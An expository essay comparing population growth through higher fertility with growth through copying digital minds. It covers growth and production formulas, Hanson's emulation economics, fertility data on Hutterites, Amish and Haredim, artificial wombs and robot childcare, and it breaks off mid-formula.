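# More births or more digital minds: two routes to rapid population and economic growth

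## Population, output and what a digital mind is

The number of minds at work in an economy can grow in two ways. One is the fertility route, in which people have more children who survive to working age. The other is the digital route, in which people copy software onto more computers once it can do the work of a human mind. Economists have studied the fertility route since Malthus. The digital route is still partly hypothetical, but the economist Robin Hanson has been writing about it since the early 1990s, and a small literature on growth under advanced AI has since used similar models.

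If a new technology let the number of working minds grow much faster than it does today, the simplest growth equations would give the same output whether those minds were born or copied, because a worker of either kind adds the same amount. The two routes differ in how quickly new workers can appear, who pays for them and who keeps what they earn.

### Growth rates and output per head

A quantity that grows continuously at a rate g doubles every 0.693/g years, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. At 4% a year, it doubles in about 17 years. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, takes 4.3% as the familiar growth rate of world output, which gives a doubling every 16 years. Modest differences in the rate compound into large differences in output. Over a century, growth at 2% multiplies output about sevenfold, and growth at 4.3% multiplies it more than seventyfold.

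Total output is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Output per head is that total divided by the population, and its growth rate is roughly the growth rate of output minus that of population. If output grows at 3% a year and population at 1%, output per head grows at about 2%, so total output doubles in about 23 years and output per head in about 35. Extra people can therefore enlarge an economy without making anyone in it richer. Total output can also grow while the population shrinks, provided that output per worker rises faster than employment falls. *Which Economies Grow with Shrinking Populations?*, from Economist Writing Every Day, calls this condition "a big if".

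Output per head depends on who is counted. In *The Wealth of Working Nations*, Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao (2024) argue that it has become a misleading measure for ageing rich countries because their working-age populations are changing so much. They prefer output per adult aged 15 to 64. A baby boom similarly distorts output per head, because it adds people long before it adds workers.

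The ambiguity is far larger with digital minds. For example, if 100 people produce 100 units of output, and 900 digital minds then join them and raise output to 400, output per human quadruples but output per mind falls by 60%. Similarly, in Hanson's model, consumption per mind falls quickly, but income per human can rise as long as people keep a constant share of the capital.

### The production function

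Economists summarise how an economy turns inputs into output with a production function. In words, output depends on how much labour there is, how much capital there is for that labour to work with (machines, buildings, roads) and how good the available methods are. A common form, known as Cobb–Douglas, is

Y = A × L^α × K^β

where Y is output, L labour, K capital and A the level of technology. The exponents α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how strongly output responds to each input: 1% more labour raises output by about α%. In terms of growth rates the formula becomes a sum:

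growth of Y = growth of A + α × growth of L + β × growth of K

Both routes work through the formula's single labour term, so it gives the same output for 10% more adults as for 10% more copies of a digital mind. With illustrative values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.3, output grows at 2.5% a year when technology grows at 1%, labour at 1% and capital at 3%. If labour growth jumps to 10% and nothing else changes, output growth rises to 7.9%, but output per worker falls at about 2% a year instead of rising at 1.5%.

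Output per worker falls here because of diminishing returns. With the other inputs fixed, each additional unit of one input adds less output than the unit before. With the same illustrative exponents, doubling the workforce multiplies output by only 1.52. Ten times the labour gives about four times the output, hence the 400 units in the earlier example. Doubling capital as well as labour raises the multiple to 1.87, and the remaining shortfall can be read as the effect of land and other inputs that have not doubled. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the field, instead assumes that doubling all inputs doubles output, so α and β sum to one. Hanson keeps the sum below one, partly because growth in his model would otherwise accelerate without limit.

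Diminishing returns also explain why saving and investment alone have not kept incomes growing. As long as machines need people to work with them, each additional machine per worker adds less output, and growth in output per head fades. Trammell and Korinek note that, by most estimates, capital substitutes for labour less well than the Cobb–Douglas formula implies, so a shortage of labour would hold back output sooner than the figures above suggest.

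An input's marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of it. For labour in this formula, it equals α × Y/L, so it is proportional to output per worker. In a competitive market, the wage equals labour's marginal product because, as Trammell and Korinek explain, a rival firm will bid for any worker who earns less, and an employer will lay off any worker who costs more.

### Complements and substitutes

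Two inputs are complements if more of one raises the marginal product of the other. Capital complements labour in the formula above: doubling K, with L fixed, raises the wage by 23% under the illustrative exponents. A substitute does the same work as the input it competes with. Hanson represents machines intelligent enough to replace people by writing L = H + U, where H is human labour and U the labour of the machines. If U grows from nothing until it equals H, labour doubles and the wage falls by 24%, unless capital or technology grows too. A computer can thus push wages up or down depending on whether it belongs in K or in L. (A newborn who grows up and looks for work belongs in L as well, so large families also supply substitutes for existing workers.)

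Machines can replace some workers while making others more productive. Hanson pictures the economy as a long list of jobs, each of which is worth more when the others are done well. A machine that takes over bookkeeping displaces the bookkeeper but makes the firm's drivers and sales staff more productive. While machines do few jobs, the productivity gain outweighs the displacement and human wages rise with the economy, as they have for two centuries. Once machines do most jobs, little human work is left for them to complement. Hanson cites horses as a precedent, since carriages made them more useful before cars replaced them. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) adds the political argument that people remain indispensable and keep their bargaining power when machines complement their work, but lose that power when machines can replace them.

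### Emulations and designed AI

A digital mind is software that can do the work of a human mind, whether or not it is conscious. The term covers both designed AI and emulations. Designed AI is a system that engineers build and train without reproducing any particular brain. An emulation (Hanson also says "upload" or "em") is a simulation of a particular scanned brain, accurate enough to behave as that brain would.

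*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes how a brain might be copied onto a computer. Researchers would first learn how small units of the brain, such as synapses or single cells, change state in response to their neighbours. They would then take one brain apart, record the state and connections of every unit, and run the complete model on a computer. They would not need to understand how the brain thinks at any higher level. Hanson compares this to moving a program to a new machine without rewriting it.

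*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) applies a stricter test. It defines an emulation as a model that reproduces the internal causes of behaviour at a chosen level of detail, and a simulation as one that only matches the outputs. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An employer would care about the distinction only where it affected the work. Software that drafts contracts as well as a given lawyer has the same marginal product as the lawyer, however it works internally, though according to the report a simulation is more likely to fail on unfamiliar cases.

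Growth models mostly don't distinguish between digital minds that began as brain scans and those that began as training runs. Hanson names both as possible sources of machine intelligence, then treats them as one. In his model, people either consume output or spend it on ordinary capital, ordinary computers and machine workers, so the number of machine workers depends on investment, while the human population follows a path fixed in advance. Whatever the software's origin, investors will pay for one more machine worker as long as its wages cover the interest on the purchase and the loss in value as hardware gets cheaper. Parents spend money on children too, but seldom for a financial return. Each child also needs an upbringing and an education, whereas a copy of an emulated lawyer could start practising at once, according to the 1994 essay.

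The two kinds of digital mind differ more in what they want and in what others might owe them. An emulation would start with the memories, attachments and desires of the person it was copied from. Hanson compares an emulation's decision to copy itself with a parent's decision to have a child. An emulated lawyer would ask what the copy would cost, what it could earn and whether its life would be worth living. A designed AI inherits no such preferences. Its developers try to instil its dispositions in training, and its owner decides how many copies to run.

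Some writers see an emulation's inherited human motives as a safeguard. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that an emulated human would be "aligned or mostly-aligned AGI, in a sense", meaning a general machine intelligence whose aims already largely fit human ones. It also warns that such a person would be extremely powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity. Hanson expects ordinary human motives to last only a short time. He predicts that lenders would favour capable people willing to work for very little pay, that those people would have the most copies, and that the typical emulation would soon share the values of a few unusual volunteers.

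An emulation would act as if it had feelings, because the person it was copied from did, and Hanson expects many people to believe that it has them. He thinks it would be especially unwise to treat emulations as property, since sharply segregated classes have a history of revolt. He extends the warning to any designed AI capable of wanting to rebel, so it doesn't clearly separate the two kinds of digital mind. Legal status would determine who receives the income, though total output could be the same either way. An emulation with the rights of a person would keep its wages after repaying whoever financed its hardware, while the earnings of a designed AI that someone owns would go to the owner.

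### Where things stand in late 2026

World fertility is close to replacement fertility, the level at which population stops growing in the long run. Replacement fertility is about 2.1 children per woman where child mortality is low. Fernández-Villaverde explains in an interview with Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, that it is above 2 because women bear about 105 boys for every 100 girls and some girls die before they can become mothers. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, put the world average at about 5 children per woman in 1950 and a little above 2 today, and report that two-thirds of people live in countries where fertility is below 2.

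Estimates differ on whether world fertility has already fallen below replacement. In August 2026 Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick concluded that it likely has, for the first time, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). They calculate at most 2.19 births per woman in 2026, against a global replacement rate of about 2.20, which is higher than the usual 2.1 because more children die in poor countries. They acknowledge that this gap is within measurement error. The United Nations figure for the year is 2.23, according to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, and the UN's central projection puts the crossing two decades away, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. Either way, population will keep growing for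 some time, because the large generations born in the late twentieth century have had their children while their own parents are still alive. Human biology would allow birth rates far higher than today's.

Nobody has emulated a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues found meaningful progress only in small animals. Models of a roundworm reproduce some of its basic behaviour, and models built on the complete wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain predict how its circuits respond in feeding and grooming. Researchers have imaged about one cubic millimetre of human cortex finely enough to see synapses. By autumn 2025, they had fully checked the tracing of 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

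The cost of mapping neurons has fallen steeply, from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first roundworm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. A wiring diagram would not be enough, because researchers also need to know how the neurons behave, and no method can yet record every spike from nearly all the neurons of any animal at once. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away. Faster AI research could shorten that time, but nobody knows by how much.

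In late 2026, the leading companies already run a great many copies of the same designed AI at once, sometimes with several working on one project. Developers train a large neural network once, at great expense, and can then load the resulting file of numbers onto as many machines as they can buy or rent. Such a system is a digital mind, in the sense used above, for the jobs it can do from start to finish. The stock of suitable hardware limits how many copies can work at once.

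Hanson's 1994 scenario, in which emulations arrive before human-level designed AI, now looks unlikely. His economics of copying still applies to designed AI with little change, because it assumes only that investors can pay to duplicate workers. His account of a mind weighing whether its copy would have a life worth living is harder to apply to designed AI, because it depends on the mind coming from a brain scan.

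## How fast births can raise a population

How fast births can raise a population depends on how many children each woman has and how old she is when she has them. With ordinary human reproduction, the fastest sustained growth is about 4% a year, and a few communities with very large families have grown at close to that rate. New technology could raise this limit, but by much less than one might expect from the number of extra children.

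### The growth formula

Let R be the number of daughters per woman who survive to childbearing age, and T the average age of mothers when they give birth. Each generation of women is R times as large as the one before it and follows it by about T years. A population growing at a continuous rate r multiplies by e^(rT) in T years, so e^(rT) must equal R. Solving for r gives

r ≈ ln(R) / T

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula appears in the University of Idaho's *Fish & Wildlife Population Ecology*, a set of course notes, and applies to people as well as to deer. At replacement fertility R is 1, its logarithm is zero and the population stays constant.

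The formula also explains why populations grew so slowly for most of history despite large families. *The Global Decline in Human Fertility* puts the average in Neolithic times at four to six children per woman, at least half of whom died before they could have children themselves. If a woman had five children and half survived, R was about 1.2. With a T of 28 years, the population would then have grown by at most 0.7% a year.

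Because the formula treats generations as separate, it is only approximate, as UBC's *Biology 303* points out. In reality a mother may have children over two decades or more. Stanford's *Formal Demography Workshop* derives the exact version, known as the Euler–Lotka equation:

1 = ∫ e^(−ra) l(a) m(a) da

Here l(a) is the chance that a woman survives to age a, and m(a) is the rate at which women of that age have daughters. The growth rate is the value of r that makes the two sides equal. The factor e^(−ra) discounts later births, much as an interest rate discounts later payments. A daughter born when her mother is 40 adds less to growth than one born when her mother is 20, because she starts her own family 20 years later.

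### Nine children per family

Suppose every married woman has nine children, one every two years from age 23 to 39. About 4.4 of them will be girls. If a few girls die young and a few never marry, R is about 4. The average age at birth is 31, so the population grows by ln(4)/31, or about 4.5% a year. The Hutterites came close to this.

The Hutterites are an Anabaptist community who live on communal farms in western Canada and the northern United States. They oppose birth control, and avoided it very strictly until the mid-twentieth century. According to *Modelling the age pattern of fertility*, married women born up to the early 1900s had around 10 children each. Preachers checked the family records, which gave researchers complete birth histories for 562 families. *Fertility of Ultra-Orthodox Jews in USA* credits the Hutterites with the world record for fertility within marriage.

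*Declining Fertility in a Religious Isolate* (Laing 1980) compared the Hutterites of Alberta in 1971 with the whole North American Hutterite community around 1950, which Eaton and Mayer had described in a 1953 study. In 1950 the Hutterites had 45.9 births a year per thousand people. After subtracting deaths, their population was growing by 4.15% a year, and at that rate it would double in just under 17 years. The growth rate in the illustration is slightly higher, but raising the average age at childbirth from 31 to 33 would remove nearly all of the difference.

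By 1971 growth had slowed to about 3.55%, and both terms of the formula had probably changed. Women were marrying at an average age of nearly 25, up from 22, which raises T. Married women were also having fewer children, and the share of women over 30 who had never married had risen from 5.4% to 14.8%, both of which lower R. The slowdown seems to have continued. Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies* counts 483 colonies in 2009 and 544 in 2024, growth of only 0.8% a year. Colonies split when they approach 150 members, so their number is a rough guide to the population.

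Other communities with large families have grown at similar rates. *High Fertility of Old Colony Mennonites in Mexico* (Felt, Ridley and colleagues, 1990) reports a median of 9.5 births among women over 45 in one group, compared with 10.4 for the Hutterites. The Amish population of North America has grown 3.5% a year over the past century, doubling about every 19.6 years, according to Elizabethtown College figures in MercatorNet's *One group of Americans has the highest fertility in the world*.

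The best present-day example is Israel's ultra-Orthodox, or Haredi, population. The *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025) puts its growth at around 4.2% a year, the fastest of any population in a developed country. Haredi women now have 6.5 children on average, down from 7.5 twenty years ago. If the average age at childbirth is 30, the formula gives annual growth of 3.9% for 6.5 children and 4.3% for 7.5. Actual growth lies between the two, as expected, since many of today's young parents were born when fertility was higher.

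Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who studies the economics of advanced AI, gives the same ceiling in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, where he estimates that ordinary reproduction limits human population growth to around 4% a year. He uses reproduction as an example of a process that takes a fixed amount of time however many people work on it, since nine women cannot produce one baby in one month. This limit hardly mattered when technology took a thousand years to double what an economy could produce, because population had time to catch up. It begins to matter when the economy doubles every 20 years or so.

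### Which technologies could raise the ceiling

An artificial womb that could carry a child from conception to birth would mainly raise R, since the number of children would no longer depend on how many pregnancies a woman could go through. It would also lower T somewhat, because parents could have all their children at once instead of spacing them over 16 years. If the nine children in the illustration were all born when their mother was 25, growth would rise from 4.5% to 5.5% without larger families. Shortening gestation would do little, since it takes up only nine months of T.

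No such device exists, and the systems now in development would take over near the middle of pregnancy, for babies born far too early. One of the most advanced is FetaLife, a project run by two Barcelona hospitals and the city's university. It places the fetus in a capsule of synthetic amniotic fluid and supplies oxygen and nutrients through the umbilical cord, so the fetus does not yet have to breathe air. The team has kept a sheep fetus alive in the system for 21 days of a pregnancy that normally lasts about five months, according to El Español's *La incubadora líquida que reproduce las funciones del útero materno para neonatos* (2026). One of the team's sheep, Gaia, was developing normally more than 17 months later, as Informativos Telecinco's *Crean una incubadora líquida para bebés "extremadamente prematuros" que imita el útero* (2026) reported in October.

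FetaLife hopes to begin its first human trial in late 2028 or early 2029. The trial would test safety and feasibility in babies born between 22 and 26 weeks. Spain has 500 to 600 such births a year. Even if the trial succeeds, a woman will still have to carry the child for the first five months. The device would therefore raise R only by saving some babies who now die, and such deaths are a tiny share of births in rich countries.

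The American company Colossal Biosciences has hatched healthy chicks from an artificial egg and calls this a step towards an artificial womb, according to Geo News' *Scientists hatch live chicks in artificial egg, 'stepping stone' toward artificial wombs*. The company moved early embryos into a 3D-printed shell with a membrane that lets oxygen through, and incubated them for 18 days. But birds already develop outside the mother, with most of their food in the egg. A human embryo has to implant in the womb and grow a placenta, and the artificial egg supports neither process.

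Robot childcare would also raise R. Shulman points out in the 80,000 Hours interview that hiring people to care for a child around the clock takes a team working in shifts. Capable robots could give every child constant attention, so parents could raise far more children than their own time allows. He also expects individual tutoring to improve children's education. Better teaching might shorten schooling by a few years, but children would still need time to grow up.

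Longer fertile lives would speed growth less than it first appears, because they would raise both R and T. The growth rates here come from the exact equation, since the simple formula becomes unreliable when births are spread over many decades. They assume that four in every nine births are daughters who will have children on the same schedule as their mothers. If the woman who has a child every two years from age 23 stops at 39, after nine children, the population grows at 4.6% a year. If she continues to 79, she has 29 children, but growth rises only to 5.9%. If she never stopped and never died, it would reach 6.0%. By the time the later children arrive, the earlier ones have grandchildren, so a few more births in the oldest generation make little difference. Longer fertility could even slow growth if people used it to postpone having children. The same nine children, born 20 years later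 in their mother's life, would give growth of only 2.7%.

Ending ageing would not by itself change either term much. R counts only the daughters who reach childbearing age, and in rich countries nearly all daughters already do. Keeping people alive after they have finished having children makes the population larger but does not add to births. *Demographic Consequences of Defeating Aging* (Gavrilov and Gavrilova, 2010) projected the effect on Sweden, which had 9 million people in 2005. Max More summarises the results in *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer*. Without any intervention, the population would fall by a third by 2105. If people stopped ageing at 60, the median lifespan would rise to 134 years for men and 180 for women, but the population would be only 22% larger after a century, which is growth of 0.2% a year.

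Ending death would have added little to growth, even in the fastest-growing communities. The Hutterites of 1950 had only 4.4 deaths per thousand people a year, so preventing every death would at first have raised their annual growth rate by less than half a percentage point. A treatment that also kept people fertile would have a larger effect, but by the calculation for longer fertile lives, that effect would also be limited unless people had children faster or started younger.

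### Twenty children each

The technologies that raise R could be used together. Suppose artificial wombs and robot childcare made it possible to have 20 surviving children per person, or 40 per couple, at an average parental age of 25. If people chose to have that many, the population would grow at a rate of ln(20)/25, or about 12% a year, and double in a little under six years.

Five times as many surviving children per person as in the Hutterite illustration would therefore raise growth less than threefold, and part of that increase comes from the lower T. Further increases in family size would add less and less, as these illustrative growth rates show:

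| Surviving children per person (R) | T = 30 | T = 25 | T = 20 | T = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.6% | 5.5% | 6.9% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 10.0% | 12.0% | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| 40 | 12.3% | 14.8% | 18.4% | 24.6% |
| 200 | 17.7% | 21.2% | 26.5% | 35.3% |

If people have 20 children each at age 25, doubling the number of children raises annual population growth by 2.8 percentage points. Having the same 20 children five years earlier raises it by 3 points. This is because growth rises only with the logarithm of the number of children (R), but is inversely proportional to the age at which people have them (T). Once families are very large, growth is limited mainly by the time a child takes to become a parent.

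In 1994, Hanson predicted that economic growth would before long overtake the fastest possible rate of human births. Wealth per person would then have to rise, "at least until artificial wombs were created". Artificial wombs would raise the maximum birth rate, but an economy growing much faster than 12% a year would still outpace births unless families became even larger or parents much younger.

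The formula assumes that the number of births depends on the number of parents. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman briefly imagines someone using artificial wombs and robot nannies to create a billion children, which he calls "a weird thing to do". The number of parents would then no longer limit births, which could rise as fast as factories could build the equipment. The children would still need to grow up before they could work.

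Shulman's comparison with octopuses shows that the 4% ceiling is specific to human biology. An octopus can lay hundreds of eggs, so he estimates that its population could grow by hundreds of percent a year or more. The same formula gives a similar answer, ln(100)/1 or 460% a year, if 100 daughters of each mother survive and a generation takes one year. Most of the difference from humans comes from the octopus's shorter generation time, T. With only four surviving daughters per mother, an octopus population would still grow at 139% a year, while a human population with 100 surviving daughters per mother and a T of 25 years would grow at 18%.

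Rob Wiblin, who conducts the interview, points out that larger and more complex organisms tend to reproduce more slowly. Shulman replies that much of this is because food is hard to find. Given unlimited feed, chickens bred for meat grow far heavier in six weeks than wild adult chickens. But people also spend years learning what they need to know as adults, and more food would not shorten that. Wiblin adds that nobody understands human biology well enough to make people grow up much faster.

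### Dependants and the delay before work

Fast growth through births fills a population with children. In a steadily growing population each year's births outnumber the last, so the youngest age groups are always the largest. *Population aging and endogenous economic growth* gives the share of people at age a as βe^(−βa), where β is the birth rate. If nobody dies, the birth rate equals the growth rate r, and adding up the ages from 0 to 20 gives

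share under 20 = 1 − e^(−20r)

At 4% growth, about 55% of the population is under 20, so each adult has 1.2 young people to support. At 12% growth, 91% is under 20, and each adult has 10 to support. The formula fits Israel's Haredi population, which is growing at 4.2%. It predicts that 57% of Haredim are under 20, the same share that Cahaner and Malach report. In Israel as a whole, 31% of people are under 20.

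So many dependants make a community poorer per person unless its adults earn unusually well. Haredi households spend 42% less per person than other Jewish households in Israel, partly because their families are larger and partly because many rely on one earner who works few hours for low pay.

The burden would be lighter if people started work earlier. Hutterite children generally leave school at 15, and young men then spend about two years as apprentices, according to *Transmission and prevention of influenza in Hutterites*. In a population growing at 12% a year, starting work at 15 instead of 20 would raise the share of people old enough to work from 9% to 17%. But modern professions require longer training, and if everyone trained until 25, only 5% would be old enough to work.

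Output lags behind births for the same reason. Ignoring deaths, the number of people over 20 today equals the whole population 20 years ago. If births rose sharply tomorrow and the population began to grow at 12% a year, it would be 11 times as large after 20 years, but none of the extra children would have joined the adult workforce yet. Output might even fall in the meantime if adults left their jobs to look after them.

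After that, the workforce would also grow at 12% a year. With the illustrative labour exponent of 0.6 used earlier, this alone would add about 7 percentage points to annual output growth, and more if investment kept pace. But someone would have to start paying for the children's food, housing and schooling two decades before the first of them started work.

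## Whether people would choose to have many more children

Human biology would let a population grow by about 4% a year, yet the average woman worldwide has little more than two children, mostly by choice. Artificial wombs would raise the biological limit, but they would add little to population growth if couples still stopped at two. For births to rise a lot, either most people would have to choose to have larger families, or the minority who already have them would have to become a much larger share of the population.

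### Why birth rates fell

The large families and high child mortality of earlier times ended with the demographic transition, which took place as societies grew richer. *Controversy and Consensus on the Demographic Transition* (Vogl, 2026) describes its usual course, in which death rates fall and population growth speeds up, then birth rates fall and growth slows again. World population growth peaked in the 1960s at just over 2% a year, about half the Hutterites' rate in 1950.

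Better survival explains only part of the fall in births. When fewer children die, parents need fewer births to have the same number of surviving children. Ager and colleagues, whom Vogl cites, found that after the smallpox vaccine arrived in Sweden, women gave birth to fewer children but had no fewer surviving children. Contraception alone does not explain the rest. In a randomised trial in rural Burkina Faso, where women have about five children, free contraception had no effect on births. Over time and across countries, fertility has mostly followed the number of children people say they want.

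Economists explain the change in how many children people want mainly by the cost of raising them. Parents give up pay for each hour they spend on childcare, so higher wages make children more expensive as well as making parents richer. Women's wages matter most, because women do most of the childcare. Vogl gives two examples that separate these effects. In Sweden, a rise in the world price of butter raised the wages of women, who had an advantage in dairy work, and they had fewer children. In Brazil, genetically engineered soy raised incomes but reduced women's job opportunities, and births went up.

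Parents can also spend more on each child instead of having another. As schooling began to raise earnings more, parents kept their children out of work for longer, which made each child more expensive. Pensions also gave people less reason to have large families, since parents no longer needed children to support them in old age. A pension reform in Brazil reduced fertility, as this account predicts.

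Fertility fell in France before it fell in England, even though England industrialised first, so costs alone cannot explain the timing. Small families spread outwards from the area around Paris, and outside France they caught on first in places with cultural and linguistic ties to France. In Brazil, television programmes that featured small families hastened the decline in fertility. According to Vogl, most researchers now agree that economic change altered how many children suited parents, while culture affected when and where parents adjusted.

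Hanson puts more weight on status. *My Fertility Posts*, the index to his blog posts on fertility, summarises his view that people copy high-status people, some of whom gained that status partly because they had fewer children. In another entry, he takes up Richerson and Boyd's suggestion that prestigious people now spend longer preparing for their careers, which leaves them less time for children.

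Israel shows how far norms can offset the demands of raising children on parents' time. Cahaner and Malach report that 81% of Haredi women have jobs, about the same share as other Jewish women there, yet they have 6.5 children on average. Other Jewish women have 2.2, which is also high for a rich country.

### Whether robots would lead to larger families

There is some evidence for each reason to expect that robots able to look after children would lead to larger families, but it points to a smaller effect than those reasons suggest. If the cost of parents' time keeps families small, robots should make them larger by reducing the time parents need to spend on childcare. People would also be richer, and many already say they would like more children than they have.

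In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman disputes the claim, which he tentatively attributes to the computer scientist Tim Berners-Lee, that nobody would ever want a robot to look after their children. He expects a mature robot nanny to outdo the best human one. It would be funnier, know the child better and draw on experience with millions of other children. It would never lose interest when the parents left the room, and it could give expert medical help in an emergency. He also points out that where incomes are roughly equal, an hour of someone else's care costs about as much as a parent earns in an hour. Few parents could afford human care day and night, but a robot would cost almost nothing by comparison.

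This is a strong argument that parents would choose robots over hired help, but a weaker one that they would have many more children, because people who want children usually want to spend time with them. A couple with ten children and ten robots would still have to divide their own attention among all ten children. Shulman suggests that parents could adjust how strongly a child bonds with the robot rather than with them. But if they want the child to bond more strongly with them, they will probably have to spend many of the hours that the robot was meant to save. Very rich families can already hire staff around the clock, and few of them have ten children. Robots good enough to raise a child might also be good company for adults, some of whom might then never look for a partner.

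Public childcare is the nearest thing so far to a test of whether people would have more children if robots helped look after them. The Nordic countries have subsidised it heavily for decades, and their fertility is well below replacement. Even the rich countries that try hardest to encourage births have not raised fertility back to replacement. Fertility might have fallen further without this help, though. Nurseries also close in the evening, so they replace much less of a parent's time than a robot could.

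Vogl finds that among low- and middle-income countries since the Second World War, fertility fell more in those whose economies grew faster. But growth in those countries raised wages, so parents gave up more pay for each hour they spent on children instead of work. Income from owning machines would make people richer without raising their wages, so it may not reduce fertility in the same way.

A simple formula shows how much depends on this. Suppose people spend a fixed share s of their income I on children. Each child takes a fraction κ of a parent's working time, which would otherwise earn w, and costs a further p in housing, schooling and so on. Then

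children per person = s × I / (κw + p)

In the illustration below, income starts at 100, all of it from wages. People spend 15% of their income on children, each child takes 10% of a parent's working time, and other costs are 5 per child.

| Case | Cost of a child | Children per person |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 15 | 1.0 |
| Wages and other costs per child both quadruple | 60 | 1.0 |
| Robots take over 80% of the parents' time | 7 | 2.1 |
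| Robots as above, and income from capital raises the total to 400 | 7 | 8.6 |
| Robots and capital income as above, but other costs per child quadruple | 22 | 2.7 |

The last two rows differ because parents spend different amounts on each child. If parents use their extra wealth to buy better homes, schools and opportunities for the same few children, most of the effect disappears. Even 2.7 children per person is more than five per couple, enough for population growth of about 3.3% a year. But that assumes people who are four times as rich still spend 15% of their income on children. If they spent 6%, they would again have about one child each.

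Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, includes the cost of parents' time in a model of the whole economy, with AI as a separate kind of capital. Better AI raises fertility modestly because it makes households richer, while longer lives lower it because people save more for retirement. If AI replaces labour easily enough, however, wages and births both fall. Yango considers this case implausible because it requires AI to substitute for labour far more easily than standard estimates suggest. Those estimates, though, describe machines that do only part of what workers do. Digital minds and robots able to do any human job would replace labour easily enough for wages and births to fall in the model. The model also holds fixed the time each child takes, so it leaves out robot childcare.

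People in rich countries want, on average, slightly more children than they have. In surveys, the average preferred number is above 2.1 almost everywhere, while actual fertility is lower. If every woman had 2.3 children, at an average age of 30, the population would grow by only 0.3% a year. If robot childcare did no more than let people have the number of children they already want, most rich countries would return to roughly stable populations.

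The number of children people want has fallen along with the number they have, and it could rise again if children became cheap to raise and large families became fashionable. Surveys are an uncertain guide to what people want because, as Vogl notes, parents may adjust their stated ideal to match the children they already have. But growth near the biological ceiling would need most people to want eight or nine children, and no rich country is close to that.

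### Hanson's list

In August 2023 Hanson published a list of 16 ways in which the fall in fertility might reverse (listed in *My Fertility Posts* as "16 Fertility Scenarios"), with polls on which were most likely and most desirable. One is robot nannies. In several others, women might ease the conflict between children and careers by having children much later, freezing their eggs, or spending a decade parenting before starting work. Organisations might raise children on a large scale, or war or poverty might bring back large families.

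In some of the scenarios, parents are paid to have children, either by governments or by investors who receive a share of the child's future income. In a May 2024 post, Hanson favours having governments borrow to pay parents and then tax the children, once grown, to repay the debt. He argues that this would come close to what a free market would produce, though he had earlier thought nations unlikely to fund higher fertility. The plan would also be harder to finance if machines did most of the work, because the children might never earn enough to repay the debt.

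The list also includes the growth of insular subcultures with large families, which Hanson has come to think is the most likely outcome. This could happen without most people changing their minds about how many children to have.

### Whether large families could take over

According to the selection argument, children partly inherit the wish for a large family, through genes or upbringing. Groups with large families also keep most of their children as members. These groups therefore grow faster than everyone else and eventually make up most of the population, and average fertility is then high again.

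There is reasonably good evidence that genes influence how many children people have. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, report that heritability in modern societies is usually between 0.2 and 0.4, which means that genetic differences account for 20% to 40% of the variation in family size. Before the demographic transition, the figure was close to zero. Once couples could choose the size of their families, differences in how much they wanted children began to affect how many they had. Among Danish twins, heritability rose to as much as 0.4 or 0.5 during the transition.

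The United Nations assumes that fertility in rich countries will settle around a long-run average. Collins and Page replace that assumption with a standard formula for how an inherited trait changes under selection:

change in fertility per generation = h² × (θ − f)

Here h² is heritability, f is the average number of children per woman and θ is the average size of the family a child grows up in. θ is larger than f because each large family contributes more children. With the spread of family sizes assumed in the model, the difference is exactly one child. At a heritability of 0.3, selection therefore adds 0.3 children per woman each generation.

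By the end of the century, this raises projected world fertility from 1.82 to 2.21 and world population from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion. In North America, fertility reaches 2.67. Demographers would consider these large changes, but they raise the population growth rate only slightly, leaving the world population about 10% larger after 80 years.

Fertility has so far been lower than forecasts based on evolution suggested. Collins and Richards (2012), in *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population*, proposed that a recent rise in fertility in rich countries was the start of a broad recovery to above replacement. Fertility in the United States has since fallen to a record low of 1.62 in 2023. World fertility is already about 2.2, the level that Collins and Page projected for 2100. Selection may still be raising fertility, but cultural and economic change has been lowering it much faster.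 Collins and Page accept that culture could alter their forecast. They cite a model by Kolk and colleagues in which a low-fertility way of life spreads quickly, and fertility recovers only later, as the people who resist it become more numerous.

Upbringing can work faster than genes, because a community can pass on a whole way of life. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish live in North America, 32% more than in 2017. Their population grew by 3.1% a year over that period, a little below its average over the past century. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of the children join the church as adults. *How Long Until We're All Amish?* (2018) uses an older estimate that about a quarter leave. Even at that rate, five surviving children per woman would nearly double the community every generation.

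Haredi communities in Israel also keep most of their children. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Transitions Between Religious Groups among Israeli Jews* finds that about 13.3% of people aged 20 to 64 who grew up Haredi have left, and others have joined from outside. According to The Times of Israel's *Not an issue of faith, but rather of lifestyle*, the community became more closed from the 1970s, and fewer people left than before.

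Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, give the main reply to the selection argument. They divide people into a high-fertility and a low-fertility type. Let F be the number of daughters that a high-fertility woman has, and p the chance that each daughter keeps her mother's way of life. If nobody switches in the other direction, the high-fertility group shrinks whenever

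p × F < 1

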